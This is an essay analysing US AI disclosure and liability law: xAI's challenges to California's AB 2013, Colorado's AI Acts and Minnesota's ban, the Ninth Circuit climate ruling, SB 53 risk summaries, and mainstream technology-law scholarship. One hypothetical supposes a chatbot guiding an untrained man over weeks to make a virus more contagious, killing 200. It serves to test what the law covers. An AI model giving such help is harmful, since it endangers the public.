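xAI (now SpaceXAI) was interested in drug prices because it was fighting a disclosure law of its own. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics, including who owns or supplied the datasets, how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law covers models released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no minimum company size. It contains no penalty, so California would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

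xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. It argued that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. The trade secrets claim depends on how much detail a summary needs, and the statute doesn't say. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries without suing. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. SB 53 is less exposed to this claim because it lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

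On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He began from strict scrutiny, as Ninth Circuit precedent required, but found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. xAI had argued that California really wanted to eliminate certain biases in AI. Bernal replied that this idea came from a supporter's testimony and that the statute doesn't require companies to discuss bias.

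Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has hardly used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed. xAI lost at this stage because it had to show that it would probably win, and had offered what Bernal called "generalizations and hypotheticals," according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also warned of "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

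xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI has posted a summary of its own, which names broad sources such as public internet data.

### The climate ruling

Nine days before that hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge by business groups to two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261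 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Like Bernal, the panel was deciding only whether to block the laws while the lawsuit continued.

A divided panel let California collect figures on the emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. The majority held that these figures are commercial speech because they are facts about the company that matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets." The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and relied partly on studies in which mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

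SB 253 would also have required companies to report the emissions of their suppliers and customers from 2027. The panel applied strict scrutiny to this part because it concerns what other people do. Companies would often have to rely on industry averages, and the majority thought the resulting figures too inaccurate and too remote from investors' decisions to justify the requirement. A lower court now has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without this part.

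The panel blocked all of SB 261. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans. The majority regarded these as value-laden opinions on a contested political subject, set out in a framework the state had chosen.

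A published ruling generally binds later panels of the same court, so this one should help California against xAI. A company's training data sources are facts about its past operations, much like the fuel it burned last year. xAI can reply that nobody has shown that training-data summaries achieve anything comparable to a 7 percent cut in emissions.

### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment a fact or a judgment?

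SB 53 is harder to classify because a single risk summary can contain several kinds of statement. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 500 questions about growing viruses. In its summary, the developer reports that the model answered 62 percent correctly, compared with 40 percent for trained biologists. The developer then predicts that the model is unlikely to enable a beginner to start a pandemic, and concludes that the risk remaining with its safeguards is acceptable.

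The test score is as factual as an emissions figure. The prediction about beginners is closer to a climate-risk report. It also resembles the required reporting of suppliers' and customers' emissions, because it depends on what strangers do with the model. Calling the remaining risk acceptable is a value judgment.

California could answer that SB 53 concerns the harm a company's product might do to others, whereas SB 261 concerned outside risks to the company itself. Regulators have long required makers of drugs and machinery to warn of harm from their products. The comparison helps California's argument, but drug labels are based on trials with patients, and no developer has data on AI-assisted pandemics. An assessment of catastrophic risk will therefore rely much more on judgment than an ordinary safety warning does.

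The summary may also not count as commercial speech. Commercial speech is supposed to matter to the people in a transaction, but a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, and someone choosing a coding assistant may not care whether it can answer virology questions. The climate ruling offers a response to this objection, because emissions also mostly harm outsiders, and the panel accepted that investors wanted to know about them. Investors in an AI company have a similar reason to ask about a disaster that could bankrupt it, but a judge might find that connection too remote, as the panel did with suppliers' emissions.

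On this reasoning, the Ninth Circuit would probably uphold a requirement to publish the test results and the description of a company's existing safeguards, but it could well strike down a requirement to publish the forecasts.

### Redrafting the risk summary

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect each disclosure to a product and the people who use it, and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They don't redraft SB 53, but their advice would change, for example, its requirement to publish a risk summary.

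A legislator who followed it might require a developer to publish, for each new model:

- which tests for dangerous abilities it ran, who ran them and what the results were
- whether the model reached any danger level that the company had set in its own framework
- which safeguards the company then applied, and whether customers get the same version that it tested

These are all statements about what has already happened. The question about danger levels uses the company's own policy as its standard, so answering it is close to publishing an existing policy, which the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could require of social media companies. A business deciding whether to build on the model could also use the answers. SB 53 already partly follows this approach, since it requires companies to summarize the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks.

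The redraft would be easier to defend, but it would tell the public less. Few readers can tell from a score of 62 percent whether to worry, and the developer's scientists are among those few. A company could also set its danger levels so vaguely that no model ever reached one, or run only easy tests. Illinois's audits might expose some of this. A legislature could instead require a company to disclose any overall conclusion its safety staff had already reached. That the staff reached it would be a fact about the company, even though the conclusion itself is an opinion. The Oregon ruling gives that approach some support, since manufacturers there have to explain their own reasons for a price. But the requirement would also give companies a reason not to write their conclusions down.

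### The case against compelled safety disclosure

*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes and colleagues, 2026), xAI's filing in the Oregon case, gives the constitutional argument in full. It argues that the First Amendment protects speakers who don't want to state a fact as well as those who don't want to state an opinion. On its account, the easier tests exist because a company that chooses to advertise has little legitimate interest in misleading its customers. A company that says nothing is not advertising, so the brief contends that when the state orders it to speak, there is no commercial speech to regulate and strict scrutiny applies.

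They also argue that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit, because disclosing almost any fact about a product would reduce what the court called "information asymmetries" between companies and consumers. A state could then make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours. Judge Forrest asked California about the same problem in November.

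The argument applies more strongly to SB 53 than to AB 2013. SB 53 requires a company with nothing to say about pandemics to discuss whether its product might contribute to one, using the state's definition of a catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges seem warier of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that describe how it works. California would also struggle to show that publishing a risk summary makes a catastrophe less likely, whereas it had studies of what emissions reporting achieves. If strict scrutiny applied, a court could ask why the state doesn't test the models itself and publish its own findings.

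Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn has helped fund, answers much of this in a brief supporting California against xAI. It argues that courts developed the narrow definition of commercial speech for advertisements and other things companies choose to say, so the definition doesn't fit reports that a company writes only because the law requires them. The nonprofit likens a training-data summary to the ingredient list on a food package and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) likewise defends relaxed review for laws that give people accurate information about products.

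The ingredient label shows why xAI's position is weak. If any company that would rather say nothing could demand strict scrutiny, many financial, environmental and safety disclosures would be in doubt. xAI's lawyers concede in a footnote that health and safety warnings may fall under *Zauderer* because of their long history. California could describe SB 53's risk summary as a safety warning, though after the acrylamide and glyphosate rulings it would have to avoid claims about danger that scientists dispute.

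These laws also seem to impose only a light burden, because the companies already publish much of this material. The brief cites documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI published about their own models, as well as a safety framework that xAI dated December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. Voluntary publication shows that disclosure is feasible, but it could also weaken the case for these laws, because the panel in the climate case suggested voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative to compelled disclosure.

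The climate ruling offers a reasonable answer to Forrest's question. A state can require a company to disclose facts about its own products and operations that matter to its customers or investors, but must meet strict scrutiny if it requires more. This rule would protect AB 2013 and most of a redrafted SB 53. It would give less protection to SB 53's current risk summary, the part that people worried about catastrophe would most like to read.

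### What a ruling on training data could decide

AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophe. The friends of the court defending it write about artists who want payment, parents who worry about child sexual abuse images in training data, and people who confide in chatbots. But the group leading them works on the safety of advanced technology. The 28 scholars and organizations that joined its brief include the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which work on more traditional questions of technology law. They share an interest in the case because the test the court chooses for disclosures about training data will probably apply to safety reports as well.

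Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undo SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the brief, compares the lawsuit to an existential risk because it is unlikely to succeed but would be very damaging if it did. A ruling that xAI hadn't proved enough would change little. If the court adopted intermediate scrutiny, as Bernal did, states would have to defend the details of each duty, and companies could delay new laws by suing, even if they eventually lost.

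The danger to New York and Illinois is less direct than the article suggests, because Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind federal courts there. Those courts could reach a different result unless the Supreme Court took up the question. The First Amendment also limits Congress, so a federal disclosure law like the draft Great American AI Act would face the same problem.

A victory for xAI might not reduce regulation of AI companies in the long run. The climate panel listed regulating emissions directly as one way to cut them without compelling speech. By the same logic, a state that couldn't require a developer to publish its security practices could still order it to improve them.

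## What mainstream technology-law scholarship asks about AI

Mainstream technology-law scholarship is mostly about people whom software already affects, such as job applicants, welfare claimants, social media users and authors. Scholars in the field, to which the privacy groups that joined the brief defending AB 2013 belong, were studying computers long before donors paid law schools to study AI catastrophes. The field has held two annual meetings, the Privacy Law Scholars Conference since 2008 and We Robot since 2012.

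### Hearings for people judged by software

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that government automation gets around two legal protections. The US Constitution requires due process before the government takes away someone's property, including many welfare benefits, which usually means telling the person why and giving them a chance to object. When an agency makes a general rule, it instead has to publish a draft and take public comments. According to Citron, programmers change a policy when they turn it into code, but nobody publishes the code for comment, and a person who loses a benefit because of the change often can't find out why.

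Her main example came from Colorado, where programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Among other mistakes, the system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that no law authorized.

Citron wanted agencies to keep an audit trail showing which rules produced each decision, test their software, publish the code, and train hearing officers not to trust the computer too readily. Courts decide how much process a person is due partly by weighing its cost against the errors it would prevent, and she argued that they should count everyone an error affects. For example, paying an expert $20,000 to check a piece of code would be too much for one family's food stamps, but if the same mistake affected 5,000 families, the check would cost $4 per family.

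Her proposals suit software that follows written rules but work less well for a model that has learned from data, because an audit trail can record the model's inputs and outputs without giving a reason that anyone could dispute. Constitutional due process also does not apply to private employers or banks, so extending her protections to their decisions requires a statute.

### Discrimination without a prejudiced employer

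*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, explains how a model can discriminate even if nobody wants it to. An employer who wants software to find good workers has to define "good" as something measurable, such as staying in the job for two years. The developer then trains the model on past workers, whose records may reflect unfair treatment by managers, and chooses which facts about applicants to include. Some of those facts, such as a home address, can stand in for race. In an early case, a London medical school wrote a program to screen applicants as its staff had, so the program marked down women and people with foreign-sounding names.

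American employment law forbids intentional discrimination, which is hard to find in such a system. It also forbids practices with a disparate impact, meaning that they disproportionately exclude a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well. Barocas and Selbst expected employers to win many of these cases, because they could defend a model by showing that it accurately predicts a job-related trait.

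Barocas later joined Emily Black and others in writing a more hopeful sequel, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024). It observes that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but reject different people, so a company that looks for the fairest of them may give up little or nothing. This makes searching for an alternative much more practical, though an applicant who has never seen the model can't easily do it.

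In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him, persuaded a federal judge in 2024 that Workday itself might be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Workday told the court that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so an ordinary harm such as discrimination can affect a very large number of people.

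### Calo's map and Kaminski's doubts

Ryan Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* appeared in 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's grant to UCLA. Calo divides the subject into justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and lost jobs. The sections on force and safety overlap with catastrophic-risk AI law, but his safety questions are closer to how well a driverless car must perform and who should certify it. He also considers whether AI might threaten humanity, but thinks the prospect is too remote to deserve much of policymakers' attention.

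In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski of the University of Colorado finds that legislators in Europe and America had largely settled on risk regulation, in which a company assesses the dangers of its system, reduces them and documents what it did. The method comes from fields such as environmental law and works best for quantifiable harms. It works badly for harms such as the humiliation of being arrested because of a false facial recognition match. It also tends to start from the assumption that people will use the technology and that the only task is to fix it. Because it aims to reduce harm across a population, it may offer nothing to a person who is injured anyway.

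Risk regulation can mean strict numerical limits, as for some chemicals, or a public report like an environmental impact statement. It can also mean little more than a company's internal risk management, which leaves most of the important decisions to the company. Kaminski's article predates SB 53, but much of her criticism applies to it, because the California law lets each developer decide how safe its models must be.

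### Privacy, platforms and copyright since 2025

Much recent privacy scholarship concerns training data. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that mass collection of personal information from websites conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent and using data only for the purpose people gave it for. Regulators have moved faster on automated decisions. California's new rules on these decisions take effect on January 1, 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces a human decision-maker. Companies must then generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Some hiring tools are exempt if they work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

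Platform law now has to deal with AI that makes harmful content as well as websites that host it. Citron spent years arguing for laws against sexual images shared without consent, and in 2025 Congress required platforms to remove such images, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a request. Minnesota went further and banned the technology that makes a clothed person look naked, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violates free speech (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*, 2026). In September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling, which xAI has appealed, therefore gives little guidance on whether a state may ban a dangerous capability, a question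 that also matters to people worried about pathogens.

Copyright scholars had argued for years about whether training on protected work is fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy without permission for certain purposes. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other, for different reasons. One held that Anthropic's training was fair use, though its library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The other ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had brought the wrong evidence, but he thought training would often be unlawful if the model's output flooded the market for the books it had learned from.

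### Colorado's first AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed many of the concerns in this scholarship. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls it the broadest AI measure that any state had enacted. The act covered software that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people. Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill* lists the fields covered, including jobs, housing, loans, health care, education, insurance and legal services.

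Developers of such systems, and the companies using them (deployers), had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact," so the Act covered accidental discrimination as well. The legislature's summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out what a deployer could do to earn a presumption that it had been careful:

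- run a risk management program, assess the system's impact and review it every year
- tell people when the system was a substantial factor in a decision about them
- let them correct wrong data and appeal a bad result, to a human if technically feasible
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

The notices and appeals resemble Citron's proposals but also apply to private companies. The duty of care addresses the accidental discrimination that Barocas and Selbst described, and the impact assessments are the kind of risk regulation that Kaminski examined. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

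### The 2026 lawsuit and the replacement

The Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI sued on April 9. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* recounts that the company brought six constitutional claims, arguing among other things that the Act would make developers promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. xAI objected particularly to an exemption for systems that treat groups differently to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, using a right to intervene under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This was the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law.

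The department argued that companies would adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid liability, and that the state would therefore be causing discrimination. Barocas and Selbst had already discussed the doctrine behind this argument. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did much better on it. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. The argument is serious against a company that changes applicants' scores by race. It is weaker against one that compares several models before using any of them, since no applicant has yet earned a result for the company to take away. xAI's complaint about the diversity exemption seems harder to answer.

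No judge has ruled on any of this, because in May Colorado repealed the Act and replaced it. The House passed the original 41 to 22 and the replacement 57 to 6. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* reports that the new law omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must disclose that they use the software, explain its role within 30 days of a bad outcome, and offer corrections and human review.

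Colorado therefore kept most of the provisions that resemble Citron's program and dropped most of the others. Individuals have somewhat clearer procedural rights, but the Act no longer requires companies to look for discrimination. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also limits human review to what is "commercially reasonable," though it defines that review quite strictly. The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the software.

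The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general won't be able to enforce it right away. In April the court accepted an agreement between the parties that also covers any replacement law. Under the court's order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general may pursue only violations that occur at least 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Colorado finishes the rules in late December, companies will probably be safe from enforcement for at least the first weeks of 2027, and perhaps much longer.

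Business and privacy groups are still contesting Colorado's law and its draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another twelve months to comply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decision-making software and doesn't let individuals sue over violations. In July the Trump administration singled out the old Act's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a proposal against state AI laws, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, although Colorado had already repealed the ban.

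### The two agendas compared

The table describes typical work in each field. Many articles don't fit it neatly.

| | Mainstream technology-law scholarship | Catastrophic-risk AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unfair decisions, loss of privacy, abusive content, unpaid use of creative work | Mass death, very large damage, loss of control over AI |
| Victim | A particular person or group, often already known | Large populations, sometimes people not yet born |
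| Evidence | Court records, audits, complaints and studies of systems in use | Capability tests, near misses, forecasts and comparisons with other technologies |
| Point of intervention | When someone uses the system on a person, or collects the data | During training, before release, or inside the company |
| Preferred legal tool | Individual rights, antidiscrimination law, consumer protection, copyright | Safety disclosure, audits, licensing, liability for extreme risk |
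| Funding | University salaries, general foundations, government grants, technology companies | University salaries and donors concerned with existential risk |

The mainstream field has also had large donors. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at Harvard and MIT. That is about five times the combined total of Open Philanthropy's three largest grants for law and AI, though much of it went to work outside law. Microsoft gave $1.7 million to start the Tech Policy Lab that Calo co-founded at the University of Washington, slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave UCLA. The donors differed mainly in their goals. A donor who wants to prevent extinction has reason to support only a few of the many kinds of technology law that a foundation interested in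 justice or democracy can support.

### A hiring system that rejects women unfairly

Suppose a warehouse company in Denver uses software to decide which applicants to interview. The software predicts who will stay for two years and marks people down for gaps in their employment. Interviews go to 180 of the 600 men who apply (30 percent) and 72 of the 400 women (18 percent). The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80 percent as evidence of disparate impact. At the men's rate, another 48 women would have had an interview.

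The company replies that people with gaps do leave sooner. Under Barocas and Selbst's analysis, that defense may well win the case. But suppose an expert builds a second model that ignores gaps and predicts just as well. With that model, the company would still offer 252 interviews, to 26 percent of the men (156) and 24 percent of the women (96). The women's rate would be about 92 percent of the men's, and the company would have no good reason to keep the first model.

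Colorado's new law would give one of the rejected women limited help. The company has to tell her that software influenced the decision. If her file shows a gap that never happened, she can have it corrected, but she has no right to correct the score. She can ask a person to reconsider her application, if that is commercially reasonable. She still wouldn't learn that women do worse than men, which she would need to know before bringing a discrimination case. The 2024 Act would have given the company a strong reason to check for the pattern every year and required it to report any discrimination it found.

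If she sues, she has to rely on existing discrimination law, and the new Act governs how the court divides the blame between the warehouse company and the software's developer. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the Act also voids contract terms requiring one of them to pay for the other's discrimination. That gives a developer more reason to test its product. In California she might get less, because the new privacy rules wouldn't cover the software if a recruiter properly reviewed each ranking.

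Catastrophic-risk AI law would hardly help her. Her loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, and the software probably took too little compute to train to reach any legal threshold. Weil's formula would add almost nothing to her damages, or to those in most of the chatbot suits.

### A model that helps someone build a pathogen

Suppose a man with little training asks a general-purpose chatbot how to make a virus more contagious. The chatbot guides him through the work over several weeks, and 200 people die.

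Colorado's law on automated decisions doesn't apply, because nobody made a decision about the victims' jobs, loans or benefits. The law also excludes general chatbots that companies don't sell for such decisions, as long as the terms of use forbid using them that way. A hearing wouldn't have helped the victims, because they didn't know the chatbot was affecting them. Discrimination and copyright law wouldn't help them either, even if the model was trained on pirated virology textbooks.

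Colorado's second AI law of 2026 concerns what chatbots say. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes duties to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and respond to signs of suicide, but it doesn't mention weapons.

SB 53 was written for dangers like this, but a developer that followed a weak safety framework and reported the incident might not have broken the law. To get compensation, the victims' families would have to sue for negligence or a defective product, as the parents in the chatbot suicide cases do. They would then depend on the same body of law that mainstream scholars study.

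Preventing the attack could also conflict with privacy. The developer's best chance of noticing the man might be to scan millions of private conversations for signs of biological research. A privacy scholar would ask who reads the suspicious ones, how long the company keeps them and whether the police can get them without a warrant. Anyone proposing such monitoring ought to answer these questions, and mainstream scholars have decades of experience with them.

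### What the 2024 agenda leaves out

The research agenda that Lawfare published in March 2024 illustrates the gap. None of its 64 questions is about discrimination, consumer privacy or copyright in training data. The closest to discrimination is about how tax law could spread the gains from AI equitably. The closest to privacy is half of a question on military influence campaigns, about how to treat the data of human subjects. Three questions deal with intellectual property, covering patents, trade secrets and rewards for safety research.

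Arbel and colleagues credited earlier legal scholars who had studied the ethical use of AI, and an agenda for one field doesn't have to include neighboring fields. But their focus on large-scale harm can't fully explain what they left out, because a hiring product that processes a billion applications can restrict opportunities for many people.

LawAI's recent output has a similar balance. Six entries on its website, starting with *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, cover AI agents escaping containment, its annual report, *Radical Optionality*, the EU commentary, automated compliance, and a federal panel on privacy. Only the panel, which the Government Accountability Office convened in January 2025, concerns a mainstream subject. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold was one of its 12 specialists, alongside the privacy scholars Jennifer King and Deirdre Mulligan. Six entries are too few to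 establish a percentage, but they fit the priorities LPP announced in 2023.

### Shared tools and shared scholars

The two fields have more in common on remedies than on harms. By a rough count, ten of the 64 questions are about audits, disclosure or civil liability, which mainstream scholars have studied for years, often with discouraging results. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software independently audited for bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and others checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. One likely reason is that employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Illinois has avoided that problem in its audits of frontier developers by using compute and revenue to decide who is covered. But its auditors will have a harder job, because there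 is no measure of catastrophic risk as simple as the ratio of two groups' interview rates, which can be used to test for bias.

LawAI also borrows directly from mainstream scholars. Its work on automated compliance starts from an essay by Paul Ohm, a law professor best known for his work on privacy, who expects AI to reduce the cost of complying with regulations to almost nothing. If he is right, small companies could afford both bias audits and safety tests, and one of businesses' main objections to the Colorado laws would be much weaker.

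Noam Kolt argues for working on both kinds of harm in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). He accepts that policymakers must deal with biased lending software and threats to privacy, but argues that they also need to prepare for rare, very damaging events, as they do in public health and finance. Like Coefficient Giving, he doubts that companies will do enough of this on their own. The dangers he stresses include systems that manipulate public information or destabilize political institutions. Platform scholars' concerns are closer to these large harms than to human extinction, so his article could plausibly connect the fields.

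Most mainstream proposals would regulate AI by use, with one agency responsible for hiring software and another for medical software. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, argues that some dangers come from the technology itself, so governments should also regulate how companies develop it. The same general-purpose model might rank job applicants and explain virology, and an agency responsible for only one of those uses has no reason to examine the whole model.

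Their argument is strongest in the pathogen case and less convincing in the warehouse case, where most of the unfairness came from the employer's records and its decision to predict who would stay for two years. A regulator could inspect the underlying model thoroughly before release without seeing either.

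## What legal academics object to, and the replies

Legal academics who object to donor-funded work on AI catastrophe mostly object to its premises or to particular legal tools. There is little criticism of LPP or LawAI by name, and the most detailed comes from John Bliss, the law professor who observed LPP's meetings. He agrees with much of what LPP does.

Several of the broader objections appeared in "Longtermism and the Law," a symposium of 16 short articles that Verfassungsblog published in August 2022. The symposium was hardly neutral, since it grew out of a Hamburg conference that the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had helped organize, and LPP counts five of the articles as its own research. LPP and its partner admitted 29 of the 67 researchers who applied to the conference, and a scholar who thought the whole subject was a mistake would probably not have applied.

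### Bliss's study of the advocates

For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss observed LPP, interviewed 53 full-time staff at 18 organizations, and attended more than 20 conferences and workshops over three years. The University of Denver paid for the study, but Bliss came to take part regularly in LPP's strategy discussions and spent a year there as a senior research fellow. LPP listed his article among its papers for 2022. Bliss says his good relationship with the group probably colors some of his interpretations. His access makes his account valuable evidence of how these lawyers make decisions, but weaker evidence of whether the decisions are good.

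His main criticism is about accountability. Lawyers in a social movement normally answer to the people they are trying to help, and those people can complain. In the 1970s, the law professor Derrick Bell famously complained that civil rights lawyers kept pursuing school integration when many Black parents cared more about the quality of their children's schools. People who will live in 2150 can't object to what LPP does for them, so some of the lawyers doubted that they "represent" future people at all. One preferred to speak of "internal accountability," which meant relying on the integrity of their own moral reasoning.

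Bliss also found that the group was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite schools, though LPP was unusually international. He suggests that people with these backgrounds may notice present suffering less, and recommends bringing in people who have experienced injustice. Many of the advocates worried that a mass movement would politicize the issue and weaken their habit of questioning their own views. That concern is reasonable, but acting on it leaves them with few outsiders in a position to tell them they are wrong.

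### Living people and known injuries

Three contributors to the Verfassungsblog symposium focus on people who are already being treated unfairly. Mark Eccleston-Turner argues that humanity can't prepare for the next pandemic without correcting deep inequalities in global health, and he expects the proposed pandemic treaty to fall far short. Abbie-Rose Hampton worries that synthetic biology undermines agreements that give countries a share of the benefits when they provide physical virus samples, because scientists can now share a virus as data instead. Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann argues that human rights for all will remain a utopia without constant struggles against abuses of power.

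Courts have practical reasons to put known injuries first. A living victim can testify, and a judge can measure the loss and order someone to pay for it. Even a suit by living plaintiffs can fail. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a climate suit by 21 young people because it thought a court couldn't give them an effective remedy.

The usual reply is that a catastrophe would also kill living people, and that poor people would probably suffer most. Sivan Shlomo-Agon and Michal Saliternik add in the symposium that international law has developed mainly by reacting to crises, which leaves it badly prepared for new threats. These arguments are persuasive when one measure meets present needs and also guards against catastrophe, as better disease surveillance does, but they don't help a government that has to choose between a hospital and a program against a disaster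 that may never happen.

Some of the advocates Bliss interviewed applied this kind of comparison to their own work, noting that the $5,000 they might spend on an event about future generations could instead save a child from a preventable disease. At that rate, the $5.1 million that LawAI spent in 2025 could have saved about 1,000 children. To do as much good for people now alive, LawAI would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people by about one in 10,000, or the chance of one that kills everyone by about one in eight million. Nobody can show that LawAI's work achieves either reduction, but neither number is absurd, and the comparison excludes any benefit to future people.

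### Democratic choice and rights

LPP's contributors disagree about how far judges should protect the future. Daniel Bertram, who wrote the climate chapter of LPP's agenda, argues for restraint in Verfassungsblog's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (2022). Every court may hear only certain cases. The International Criminal Court, for example, can't try crimes committed before July 2002. Bertram thinks a judge's first impulse should be to treat harm in the far future as outside the court's jurisdiction too, because elected politicians or specialized institutions are better suited to speculating about it.

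Bertram rejects a proposal that would let courts hear a case whenever the government's present conduct controls the rights of future people. Almost any decision could eventually affect someone's rights, so judges could intervene almost anywhere. He would make an exception for threats to democratic choice itself, such as destroying the institutions through which future citizens would govern themselves. Plaintiffs would need only a plausible case to get a hearing, but they would need stronger evidence to win.

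Four days later, on Verfassungsblog, Christoph Bublitz and Winter defended their more ambitious rule, *In Dubio Pro Futura*. It lets courts decide in favor of humanity's future, but only after every other legal rule has failed to settle the case. They compare it to the American rule of lenity, under which a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

Suppose 100 companies challenge government safety orders. The law clearly favors the company in 40 cases and the government in another 40. In the remaining 20, a judge could lawfully decide either way, and companies now win half of those. If the orders are good for the future, the new rule makes the companies lose all 20, so they win 40 cases instead of 50. Bublitz and Winter would say none of the ten additional losers had a right to win. They also argue that the present tiebreakers are worse, because studies suggest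 a judge's politics, or even the time of day, can affect a decision.

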